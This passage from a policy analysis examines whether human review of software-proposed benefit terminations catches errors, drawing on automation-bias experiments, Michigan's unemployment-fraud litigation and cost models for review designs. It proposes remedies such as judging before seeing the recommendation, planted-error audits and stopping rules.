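Older studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that people rely more on a computer when they are short of time or the task is complex. The Los Angeles trial was not designed to test this, but its timings are suggestive. Caseworkers with a chatbot took a median of about 37 seconds per question, against 38 seconds for those without one. Those with the chatbot also had to read its suggestion in that time, so they can't have had much time to check it. The researchers had also asked everyone not to look anything up, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could check it only against her own knowledge.

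If software erodes skill, staff who learned the job before the software arrived should catch more of its mistakes than staff who learned afterwards. The Allegheny screeners were in the first group. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well, but can't answer that with their data. In Los Angeles, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy, but a caseworker may have ten years' experience and little practice with a particular rule. To show that a skill had faded, researchers would need to test the same people's unaided judgment before and after long use of a tool, which neither study did.

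Reviewers may also see a mistake and let it pass because objecting would have bad consequences for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer for their decisions. The effect presumably depends on what they have to answer for. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 participants after its experiment, and they saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The caseworker who closed Walter Barry's case again because she "had to follow procedure" may have felt much the same.

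SNAP's payment error rate could add to this pressure, because it counts overpayments but not wrongful closures. If managers pass the pressure on to staff, a caseworker takes a personal risk by rejecting a closure but not by approving one. If that risk is why she defers, she should give the right answer in an anonymous test and the wrong one at work, a difference that automation bias does not predict.

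The Allegheny screeners provide some evidence that reviewers don't always take the easy option. They dropped about a third of the cases with the highest ratings, even though dropping one required a supervisor's approval. But their workload gave them a reason to turn cases away. The county investigated roughly 45 percent of calls both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more. In a benefits office, workload instead gives caseworkers a reason to accept the computer's decision, because approving a closure removes a case they would otherwise have to manage, at least until the household appeals or applies again.

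### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could quote the relevant policy so that caseworkers can check its answer. A study of doctors gives reason for caution. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 percent, but it also led to false reliance.

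The physicians also rated whether the sources cited with the advice supported it. When they had first answered wrongly and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. But citations also made wrong advice more persuasive. When the physicians had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 35 percent with one.

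The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Wrong answers that already sound plausible may be easier to find sources for. Still, the result shows that a genuine source can make a mistake look better supported than it is. A link to Ruth's wage record could mislead a caseworker in the same way, because the record is accurate but out of date.

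Choosing explanations more carefully may work better than adding more of them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted a person's income, or whether someone would reoffend, using an AI recommendation and an analysis written by a language model. For one group, an algorithm chose which parts of the analysis to show. This group relied on wrong recommendations less than people who saw all of the analysis or none of it. They also made more accurate decisions in both tasks. This is promising, but the participants were judging short profiles with a known answer, and an agency would need to learn which explanations help its own staff with its own cases.

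The case for confidence scores is weaker. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which such scores improved people's trust in a system but not necessarily their accuracy, particularly when the person and the model tended to make the same mistakes. A high confidence score would not have helped a Michigan investigator who, like the computer, accepted averaged wages as proof of fraud. General warnings may put people off good advice along with bad, though the bankers and recruiters who knew that their AI could discriminate followed it anyway.

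Nearly every policy on human review includes training, but there is little evidence about what it should contain. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that existing research does not establish which oversight techniques work in benefits delivery, or which skills reviewers need. The Los Angeles and Joint Research Centre experiments don't fill that gap, because they varied the advice people received, not their training in how to judge it.

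### From a test question to a termination

The Los Angeles trial is the closest of these experiments to Ruth's case, but its participants are caseworkers who help people apply for benefits and do not decide who gets them. Many have to know a dozen or more programs. State eligibility workers concentrate on fewer programs and have more training in SNAP, so they might reject wrong suggestions more often. But the researchers based their questions on errors that eligibility workers commonly make, and on average the caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

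The trial also made mistakes unusually common. The worst chatbot was wrong on 21 of 45 questions, and caseworkers still failed to recognize how bad it was. Real software might be wrong in one case out of 50, which would give a reviewer very little chance to learn what its mistakes look like, especially if nobody tells her afterwards which approvals were wrong. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that they had received no such feedback. In a benefits office, much of that feedback would have to come from appeals, and reviewers would get none from households that give up.

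Volunteers may take less care than officials who know that a family could lose its food benefits. They also face no backlog and no supervisor. These differences have opposite effects, so an experiment's result can't easily be converted into the share of errors that reviewers in a real office would catch. The Allegheny study had real stakes, but its screeners started with a caller's live account, whereas a caseworker confirming a termination usually starts with the computer's conclusion.

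Caseworkers can also stop using a chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation in Los Angeles that combined a randomized trial with a 14-week pilot in real offices, where use of the chatbot tended to decline. A caseworker who loses confidence in a chatbot can go back to the policy manual, but one whose queue consists of terminations that software has proposed has to deal with every one, whatever she thinks of the software.

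## What happens if an agency skips the review?

A recipient can often get a wrongful cut reversed by showing that the agency had the facts wrong. A challenge based on the lack of a proper review is much harder to win, and its chances depend on the kind of rule that required the review.

### Which rules a recipient can enforce

The Constitution ranks first, because neither a legislature nor an agency can override it. But due process mainly guarantees notice and a hearing, so it is a weak basis for requiring a person to make the first decision.

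Statutes can impose further requirements. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs/Unemployment Insurance Agency v Lucente* (2021) concerned two men who kept claiming unemployment benefits after starting full-time jobs. Under Michigan law, a claimant can protest a "determination", which the agency must then review, and can appeal the resulting "redetermination" to a judge. The agency accused both men of fraud in notices of redetermination without first issuing a determination. The court invalidated the fraud findings because the agency had skipped that step, even though neither man had been entitled to the money. Justice Zahra, dissenting in part, thought the men had lost nothing, since the notices explained the accusations and both men had appealed. The majority answered that, by that reasoning, the agency could skip the step every time without consequence.

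The same reasoning should help a claimant under section 62(f), Michigan's rule that a person must decide whether a violation was intentional. If no employee or agent examined the facts, a court could cancel the fraud finding without deciding whether the claimant had lied.

Federal statutes are harder to use against a state. People usually sue under section 1983, a civil rights law that covers violations of federal rights by anyone acting with state authority. In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that Medicaid patients could not use section 1983 to enforce a rule about their choice of provider. The Court said that conditions Congress attaches to federal money rarely give individuals a right to sue. SNAP's merit-staff rule is one of those conditions, and it concerns whom a state employs, so a recipient probably couldn't enforce it this way.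 *Barry v. Lyon* was decided nine years before *Medina*, but the plaintiffs there also showed that their notices violated due process, a kind of claim *Medina* doesn't affect.

Regulations bind agencies too, and a recipient can rely on them in her own appeal. Ruth could argue at a SNAP hearing that the state never verified her wages. But a regulation generally can't create a right to sue that Congress left out, so a class action over the same failure would be harder. A settlement can be more detailed than any of these rules, but usually only the parties can enforce it.

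Guidance and White House memoranda carry the least legal weight. The 2025 OMB memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and the Food and Nutrition Service warns on its automation memo that guidance documents normally "lack the force and effect of law". So someone whose benefits stopped can't win just by proving that the agency ignored either document. She can still cite guidance as evidence of what a binding rule means, or raise it with the federal agency that wrote it.

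This ranking is bad for recipients, because some of the most detailed descriptions of a proper review are in documents that they can't enforce.

### Who can act, and what they can order

| Who acts | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, on appeal | Get benefits restored or a penalty canceled | Usually affects one case |
| Class in federal court | Get an order to change the process, and sometimes damages | Members' cases must be similar enough |
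| Federal agency | Demand corrections and withhold money | Less money may mean fewer staff |
| Auditor | Examine many files and publish the results | Usually can't reverse a decision |
| Ombudsman | Investigate and recommend changes or compensation | The agency may refuse |

In April 2015, claimants sued Michigan's benefits agency, which was letting a computer make fraud decisions without staff review. The state's auditor general criticized the agency's handling of returned mail in July, and the agency stopped computer-only fraud decisions in August. In November, the federal Department of Labor found that Michigan had violated the Social Security Act, partly because no staff had assessed claimants' credibility and intent. The department can cut off a state's administrative grant for such violations, but that would take away money the agency needs to hire reviewers.

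Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency may not supply records for a match if it has reason to believe the receiving agency is skipping the required verification or notice. This more precise sanction stops the flawed process without reducing anyone's budget.

A recipient may not know there is anything to report. Ruth's notice did not have to tell her whether a person had decided her case. She can ask to see her case file before a hearing, but she has only 90 days to request the hearing and would probably spend it proving when the warehouse job ended. If she won, she might never learn whether anyone had read her file.

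The letter sometimes contains a clue to how the agency calculated a claimant's wages. Khadija Cole, a Michigan claimant, received a notice listing wages of $733.45 for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. Identical figures can mean that the agency divided a quarter's pay by 13, though some people do earn the same amount each week. The letter couldn't show whether an employee had approved the calculation.

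### The 2017 settlement

The April 2015 lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, settled in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement as codifying reforms the agency had already made, including review of every potential fraud case by trained staff. The agency also agreed to send fraud determinations by mail as well as email, and to keep delaying collection during appeals. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said in Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) that the safeguards would ensure claimants heard about accusations and had time to respond.

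The settlement also required the agency to re-examine old cases. The agency estimated that only 14.8 percent of its fraud findings might have come from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication", but it decided to review them all, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). Examiners overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to answer the agency's questions. *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the agency refunded $20.8 million after the review.

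Refunds returned what the state had taken, but did not pay for other harm, such as a bankruptcy.

### Cahoo: suing officials and vendors

Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sought damages for that harm in federal court from agency officials and the companies that had worked on the software. Under state law, nobody may sue Michigan without its consent, as the Sixth Circuit noted in a 2024 case. This helps explain the claimants' choice of defendants.

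Officials can claim *qualified immunity*, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In an early ruling for the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit held that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state took their property, so the case could go ahead on the facts alleged.

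In December 2020, the district court refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class of about 67,000 people because their circumstances differed. Some claimants had received confusing notices and others none, wage averaging had harmed some but not others, and "the level of human input" varied from case to case. The judge thought people penalized only for not answering a questionnaire might benefit from a class action, but the named plaintiffs who fit that description had other complications, including bankruptcies in which they had not disclosed the lawsuit.

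In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit then granted immunity to the last two officials, both supervisors. Discovery had shown that the four remaining plaintiffs were no longer receiving benefits when the agency accused them of fraud. The state took their tax refunds or wages months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. No earlier case had clearly established that this process was inadequate. Judge Batchelder dissented, arguing that the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding and that a jury should decide whether the notice was adequate.

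The majority said it would have reached the same result if employees had run every step, adding, "Technology has nothing to do with it." It also said that letting a computer program judge a claimant's intent did "not make sense", but it meant this as a criticism of policy. The plaintiffs had pointed to laws that require agency staff to examine claims. The court did not decide whether breaking those laws made the fraud findings unconstitutional, because the appeal concerned only the wording of the questionnaires and notices.

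In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022), the district court held that two vendors could be sued under section 1983 because the agency was so closely involved in their work. FAST Enterprises designed the software platform, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. CSG had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered it too punitive. Its employees had used state email addresses and led teams that included state staff. The claims against both companies were still pending when the supervisors won immunity in June 2023. Outsourcing a system therefore doesn't necessarily leave recipients with nobody to sue, but they must still prove that the company contributed to the violation.

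### Bauserman: $20 million from the state

Grant Bauserman sued in state court under the Michigan constitution. In December 2014, the agency told him he owed $19,910, and he protested on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June anyway, then concluded in September that he had been eligible and returned the money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can recover damages from the state for violations of its constitution. The court made exceptions where the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or where another branch has already provided an adequate remedy, but neither applied in this case. Claimants also don't have to show that an official policy caused the violation, so the ruling could cover a single employee's misconduct. Justice Viviano argued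 in dissent that only the legislature may create such claims, and that the majority had given lawmakers little guidance on which remedies would be adequate.

The state agreed that October to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024 to the settlement, which covers about 3,200 people, Bridge Michigan (2024) reports. That averages roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said everyone covered would receive more than they had lost. But the agency had initially estimated that the computer's fraud findings affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

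Many claimants missed out on payments because of a deadline. The Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that claimants had six months to act from the time they first lost property. The State of Michigan (2023) therefore limited payments to people from whom it had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. The initial fraud finding also had to come from the agency's "auto-adjudication process", so a claimant whose finding came from an employee would not qualify, even if the employee had done very little.

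Later cases have concerned the limits of such claims. In *Michigan Immigrant Rights Center v Governor* (2025), the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review a dispute about the notice people must give before suing the state. In another case that year, a plaintiff suing Wayne County argued that the court in *Bauserman* had expressly left open whether such damages extend to counties, which run benefit offices in some states (*Plaintiff's Reply in Support of Application for Leave to Appeal*, 2025).

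People who lose a federally run benefit such as SSI are less likely to win damages. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court has "all but eliminated" claims for damages directly under the federal Constitution unless Congress has authorized them.

### When an official did approve the cut

American courts generally presume that officials did their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions about livestock fees show how this presumption can hinder a challenge. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), traders complained that the secretary of agriculture had capped their fees without hearing or reading any evidence. The Court held that this, if true, would invalidate his order, because "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could, however, sift and summarize the evidence for him. The traders' lawyers later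 questioned the secretary in court about how he had studied the record. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said he should never have been questioned about this, because courts should not probe an official's reasoning any more than a judge's.

A recipient has a right to a decision-maker who considers the evidence, but only a limited right to ask whether that happened. In 1971, the Supreme Court allowed such questioning if there was strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior, or if the agency had left no formal findings to review. These rulings concern federal agencies, and state courts may apply different rules. In practice, it is safer to ask which files a caseworker opened and when than to ask about her reasoning.

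Computer logs can help answer those questions. Michigan's system recorded each stage of a fraud case and who had moved it forward, listing an employee's username if a person had done it and "batch" if the computer had. According to Hyon Pak's record, an employee entered his old answers and opened his cases on December 29, 2014, and about four hours later "batch" moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". Yet one employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic adjudication. Another swore that she had decided the cases herself and that Pak had not responded to the agency's questions, although he had answered three of its five questionnaires. The judge called the first employee's testimony remarkable, but he was ruling on whether to allow a class action and did not determine who had decided the cases.

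The log in Michelle Davison's case showed employees' names beside every relevant entry except one, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved it. Davison had probably moved before the agency mailed its questionnaire. By the time of the decision, she had given the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. She won a late appeal in 2017. The log was good evidence that people had taken part in the decision, but it could not show whether they had considered why she hadn't replied.

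Even review by a real employee could add little, because Michigan's staff applied the same decision trees as the computer. An examiner who followed them exactly would be named in the log but would reach the same result as the computer.

More detailed records could provide stronger evidence of whether a caseworker reviewed the facts. Suppose a log shows that a caseworker opened Ruth's file at 10:14:05, approved the closure at 10:14:11 and never opened the wage record. Unless the caseworker had studied the file earlier or on paper, she can't have examined the facts. A long gap between opening and approval is weaker evidence that she did examine them, since she may have been away from her desk. Case notes can also help. The same sentence in 400 files suggests a routine, though a careful worker may use a template. A note about a phone call to the warehouse suggests a real inquiry, but less strongly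 if software drafts the notes.

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a token approval of a benefit cut satisfies a human-review requirement. The answer should depend on the rule's wording. A six-second review would be very hard to defend under Michigan's section 62(f), but it might well satisfy SNAP's merit-staff rule.

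## What would make the review more than a signature?

A caseworker who approves a termination in six seconds has almost no chance to find a mistake. Giving her that chance takes staff time, and a made-up example shows roughly how much.

Suppose a state's software proposes 20,000 terminations a month, and 2,000 of them are wrong. If staff spend five minutes on each case and catch 30 percent of the errors, 1,400 households still wrongly lose their benefits. If staff spend thirty minutes and catch 80 percent, the number falls to 400. At 130 working hours per person a month, the shorter review requires about 13 staff and the longer one about 77.

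Five minutes is realistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check a household's income before paying benefits, and about 7.5 minutes to check more of the case. Thirty minutes would leave time to call an employer. The 30 percent catch rate is close to what British tax staff achieved with payroll records, but the 80 percent figure is a guess.

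At the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes for labor, the longer reviews cost about $333,000 a month more and prevent 1,000 more wrongful cuts, or $333 for each cut prevented. Walter Barry received $186 a month, so a wrongful cut lasting two months would cost someone like him more than the $333 needed to prevent it. But the state would pay about $250 of that $333 and save little, because the federal government pays for the benefits.

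The result depends heavily on how often the software is wrong:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrongful cuts after 5-minute reviews | Wrongful cuts after 30-minute reviews | Cost of each extra cut prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 280 | 80 | $1,667 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 400 | $333 |
| 17% | 2,380 | 680 | $196 |

The 17 percent is the share of SNAP denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal 2023 where the decision itself was inaccurate, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. It covers decisions that states had already made, using whatever mix of people and computers they had, so it isn't an error rate for software.

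Reviewers also reject some valid terminations. Suppose the thirty-minute reviewers reject 5 percent of them. If 10 percent of proposals are wrong, they protect 1,600 eligible households and let 900 ineligible ones keep their benefits. If only 2 percent are wrong, they protect 320 and let 980 ineligible ones continue. When the software is very accurate, reviewers who are slightly too generous make more mistakes than they correct. The review could still be worthwhile, because losing food benefits wrongly is worse than receiving them wrongly. A state that considered one wrongful termination as bad as four wrongful payments would still benefit from the review, even at the 2 percent error rate.

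### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

More time helps only if reviewers use it to form their own view. One way to encourage this is to hide the software's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the last case contradicted the evidence.

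Among participants who judged the case the AI rated wrongly before seeing its rating, 66 percent were right, against 37 percent of those who saw the rating first. After the first group saw the rating and could revise their answers, only 43 percent were right. The other group scored 34 percent at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who judged first also did worse on the two cases the AI rated correctly. Before seeing its ratings, 35 percent got both right, against 63 percent of those who had seen them.

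Most people who went wrong did not adopt the AI's answer. Only 25 of the 150 did, while 67 chose "medium". The bad advice seems to have made them unsure rather than convinced them. A benefits office could use that doubt by giving caseworkers a third option besides approving or rejecting a cut, such as calling the household.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite this experiment as evidence that bad advice does less damage when staff see it after making their own judgment. The experiment supports this for the first judgment but only weakly for the final one. An agency that adopts the design should therefore keep the first answer and send any disagreement to a second caseworker instead of asking the first to reconsider. The experiment did not test that arrangement, and its participants were not benefit officials.

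### What the reviewer sees and writes

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want caseworkers to see the data a recipient submitted, not just the system's interpretation of it. In Ruth's case, the caseworker would see the warehouse wages with their dates, next to her application, instead of a monthly average.

Default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, resemble Ruth's case because in both, the other side's records go unanswered. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether case files met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited the documents. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each requirement by more than a quarter. The study compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much the citations helped. In the experiment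 with physicians, citations also made wrong advice more persuasive.

Another option is "evaluative AI," which presents evidence for and against the possible answers instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it with people choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly more often with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations, by 28 percentage points. That task is quite different from reviewing benefits, but the format would suit a wage match. One column would show $7,800 from a warehouse, and the other would show that the payments stopped before Ruth applied.

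Many systems ask staff to explain themselves only when they disagree with the software. This makes agreement easier, which is the wrong incentive for catching wrongful cuts. A better rule would require a specific reason for every termination. If the form made Ruth's caseworker enter the month the household received the income, she would almost certainly notice the problem. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that written justifications for overrides still need evaluation. Written reasons for approving terminations need it too, because staff may learn to paste them in.

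### Authority and workload

A caseworker also needs to know how far she may depart from the system's answer. In Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's example of home care, staff might be able to set a new level of care or only adjust the computed one by a fixed margin. They advise agencies to document such limits and not to reward speed. The evidence that fear of blame affects reviewers comes mostly from interviews and from research in other fields, so the effect of removing penalties in a benefits office is uncertain. The advice about speed is still sensible, because an office that counts closures per hour in effect penalizes a caseworker who stops to check a case.

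Workload limits would give employees more time to review each case. An employee who spends five minutes on a case can review 1,560 terminations a month, compared with 260 at thirty minutes each. With a quota of 1,560, reviewers have no time for phone calls. A limit of 260 would give them time, though it wouldn't guarantee careful reviews.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming people eligible when staff can't review decisions in time. Benefits would then continue until someone had reviewed the termination, so the program would bear the cost of a backlog instead of the household. The state would also have a reason to hire reviewers, because payments to ineligible households could raise its payment error rate.

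### Planted errors and a stopping rule

An agency could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting terminations it knows to be wrong among the real ones. Airport security agencies test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers caught 15 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate would be 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent. If they caught 60 of 200, the range would narrow to 24 to 36 percent. Planting 200 cases would add only 1 percent to the monthly workload in the example.

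The Los Angeles trial used planted wrong answers to measure deference, but it did not test whether knowing about planted errors makes caseworkers more careful. The planted cases have to resemble real mistakes. An office could copy them from cases that people won on appeal, but it would miss the mistakes that nobody appeals. The office would also have to make sure that no planted case produced a real notice.

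An agency has reason to fix the review if reviewers catch few of the software's errors, and to stop using the software if it makes many. Landau and colleagues recommend building in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using an automated system even after the agency has spent heavily on it. They would treat a high rate of challenges as a sign that the system may need redesign or removal. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that staff should be able to switch quickly to a process run entirely by people, and that a dashboard should show when the system suddenly produces many notices about the same issue. These recommendations are not based on trials. Michigan's backlog of unemployment appeals shows that an agency can ignore such warnings for a long time if no rule requires it to act.

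Appeals also reveal errors late, and people like Ruth never file one. The agency could find errors sooner by having experienced staff reinvestigate 100 randomly chosen terminations from scratch each month, and stopping the software if 20 or more proved wrong. If the true error rate were 10 percent, this rule would halt the software by chance in only about two of every 1,000 months. If the rate rose to 20 percent, the rule would halt it in slightly more than half of all months, so the agency would probably notice within two or three months, or sooner with a larger sample.

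An agency could compare most of these designs in its own offices. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, researchers randomly chose the households for which social workers saw an algorithm's risk scores. A benefits agency could likewise hide the recommendation in half of its proposed terminations, then recheck a sample from each half.

### Green's argument against oversight mandates

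Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they create a false sense of security. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People are unable to do this.
3. A mandate therefore leaves a faulty algorithm in place and makes it look safe enough to adopt.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, front-line staff take the blame, and the officials and vendors who chose and built it avoid responsibility.
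5. Human oversight should therefore not be the main safeguard.

The second premise is too strong. Green himself notes that the Allegheny County screeners overrode many faulty scores, and the Australian officers who spoke to job seekers also caught mistakes. A more defensible premise is that people can't do this reliably under the conditions agencies usually give them. This leaves open the possibility of changing those conditions, which Green considers but expects to bring limited gains. The judging-first experiment supports his view, since most of the improvement disappeared once participants saw the wrong advice.

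Human review can make a bad tool look safe. Federal AI policy is a good example, because independent human review can excuse an agency from testing a tool. However, Michigan let a computer find fraud without any human reviewer. Agencies will sometimes adopt bad software anyway, and a reviewer might then prevent at least some of the harm.

The fourth premise is harder to support from the benefit cases. The lawsuits in Michigan were against supervisors, software companies and the state, not the examiners who approved fraud findings. But blame inside an office leaves fewer records than a lawsuit. A manager may well blame one caseworker for a wrongful cut even when the same faulty calculation caused hundreds of them.

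Green instead proposes two stages of institutional oversight. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Then the public must be able to review that justification, and a democratic process must approve it before the agency adopts the algorithm. The state in the example would have to show that its reviewers catch enough wrongful terminations, perhaps by testing them with planted errors, before the software proposed any real terminations.

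### The defense of reviewing individual cases

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with much of this. They describe human oversight as limited, want it alongside other safeguards, and think agencies should first consider whether to use an algorithm at all. But they insist that people should take part in individual decisions. They cite Green's article for the statement that human oversight "improves system outcomes", which is nearly the opposite of what he argues, though they cite him more accurately elsewhere.

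The better argument for human review is that some facts never reach the system. Software works from limited information and may handle unusual cases badly, particularly those of people with disabilities, who are often poorly represented in the data. Deciding whether someone "needs" a service or "intended" to deceive an agency takes judgment. A committee that approves a system in March can't know that one recipient will be in the hospital when her renewal form arrives in October.

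They also combine the two levels of oversight in a way that answers part of Green's complaint. If a system regularly underestimates the home care needed by people with cerebral palsy, they want staff with more authority to fix the system instead of leaving front-line staff to correct it case by case. The corrections made in individual reviews help reveal the pattern. They also want senior staff to investigate if overrides suddenly drop.

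Institutional review could become a formality too. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that agencies often invite public comment only after they have finalized their plans, and that 30 days may be too short to examine a system that took years to build. The same could happen to Green's second stage. If an elected council approves a 300-page assessment without reading it, that one careless approval affects every later case. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a safeguard applied once, before launch, can replace one applied to each person. That seems unlikely where the relevant facts differ from person to person.

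### What administrators can say against review

Delaying terminations for review costs money. Suppose review delays every termination by a week, pushing a quarter of the 18,000 valid ones past the next payment date. At $200 per household, the program would pay an extra $900,000 a month, more than twice the labor cost of the thirty-minute reviews. An agency could avoid some of this expense by reviewing a case while it waits for the household to reply.

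Backlogs can also grow quickly. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) analyzes access to SNAP as a queue, and the example shows why that helps. Thirteen reviewers spending five minutes on each case can handle 20,280 cases a month, only 280 more than they receive. If one of them is away for a month, 1,280 cases pile up, and the full team needs more than four months to clear them. While recipients keep their benefits, the program bears the expense of the delay. But if the agency moves staff from applications to reviews, new applicants wait longer for food benefits.

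Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a person's decision isn't necessarily right. The 17 percent of SNAP decisions that were inaccurate came from a system that makes merit staff responsible for eligibility. Notices were also inaccurate in 18 percent of cases, and states made errors in requesting verification in 17 percent. These figures weaken any argument that assumes the alternative to software is careful human work. They don't show that software would do better, because they don't separate human errors from computer errors.

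Administrators can also argue that automation frees staff for difficult cases. The National Governors Association advises states to concentrate on complex cases and to form a review team from their best quality-control staff. Arizona already uses data to find the riskiest cases and has experts check them, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*. This argument is strong if the staff remain, but a state that has just lost federal money for administration may prefer to cut the positions.

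### Alternatives to reviewing every cut equally

The table extends the example. Each row depends on an assumption that an agency would have to check.

| Approach | Reviewers | Wrongful cuts left | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on every case | 13 | 1,400 | Staff catch 30% of errors |
| Thirty minutes on every case | 77 | 400 | Staff catch 80% |
| Thirty minutes on the riskiest sixth | 13 | 1,200 | That sixth contains half of the errors |
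| Fix the main fault before launch, then five minutes on every case | 13 | 392 | One fault causes 72% of errors |
| Automate simple approvals, then 25 minutes on every cut | 64, including 51 from other work | Between 400 and 1,400 | The agency keeps the freed staff |

If the same 13 people review only the cases that a risk model selects, they can spend thirty minutes on each of about 3,333 cases. This catches more errors than a five-minute review of every case if the selected cases contain more than 37.5 percent of all errors. To meet that threshold, the model has to select cases with more than 2.25 times as many errors as a random selection of the same size would contain.

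States are already investing in such models for payment errors. The Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026) brought together nearly 40 people working on research and data analysis across 15 states. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to choose what staff should check before a state pays benefits: a risk score for each case, AI flags for specific discrepancies, or both. When risk scores alone and the combined method could each bring a state's error rate below 6 percent, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

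Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. Each flag takes five minutes to check, 80 percent of flags identify real errors, and reviewers correct 80 percent of those errors, so each correction takes about eight minutes on average. Without a flag, staff need ten minutes to check one part of a case and have a 50 percent chance of correcting any error there. If one part in five contains an error, each correction takes an average of 100 minutes. Real AI might perform worse, and Chohlas-Wood says its reliability remains an open question.

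The simulation also leaves out wrongful denials because it relies on payment reviews. A state could use the same kind of tool on proposed terminations to flag evidence that the household still qualifies. The tool might flag the dates in Ruth's file, but it couldn't detect a fact that nobody had recorded there. The other 16,667 households would still lose their benefits without any review, and European and British regulators would treat those as solely automated decisions.

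Testing before launch has the best result in the table for its cost. The 72 percent is the share of reversals that Michigan attributed to averaged wages in its partial review of cases handled by staff. If one fault caused that share of the errors in the example, fixing it would leave 560 wrong proposals, and even five-minute reviews would reduce them to 392. That is slightly fewer than 77 reviewers would leave with the fault in place. Landau and colleagues recommend testing systems on real cases and running pilots before launch, and say that nobody in a test should end up worse off than under the old process. They also recommend testing again after significant changes, since an update can introduce a new fault. Testing works best on errors with a common cause and does less for recipients with unusual circumstances.

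The last approach lets software approve benefits but sends every cut to a person. If the software took over 40,000 simple renewals a month that had each taken staff ten minutes, it would free about 51 people. Together with the original 13, they could spend 25 minutes on every proposed termination. Because households may have to repay mistaken approvals, the agency should limit the software to cases where nothing has changed. It would also have to count closures for missing paperwork, like Ruth's, as cuts.
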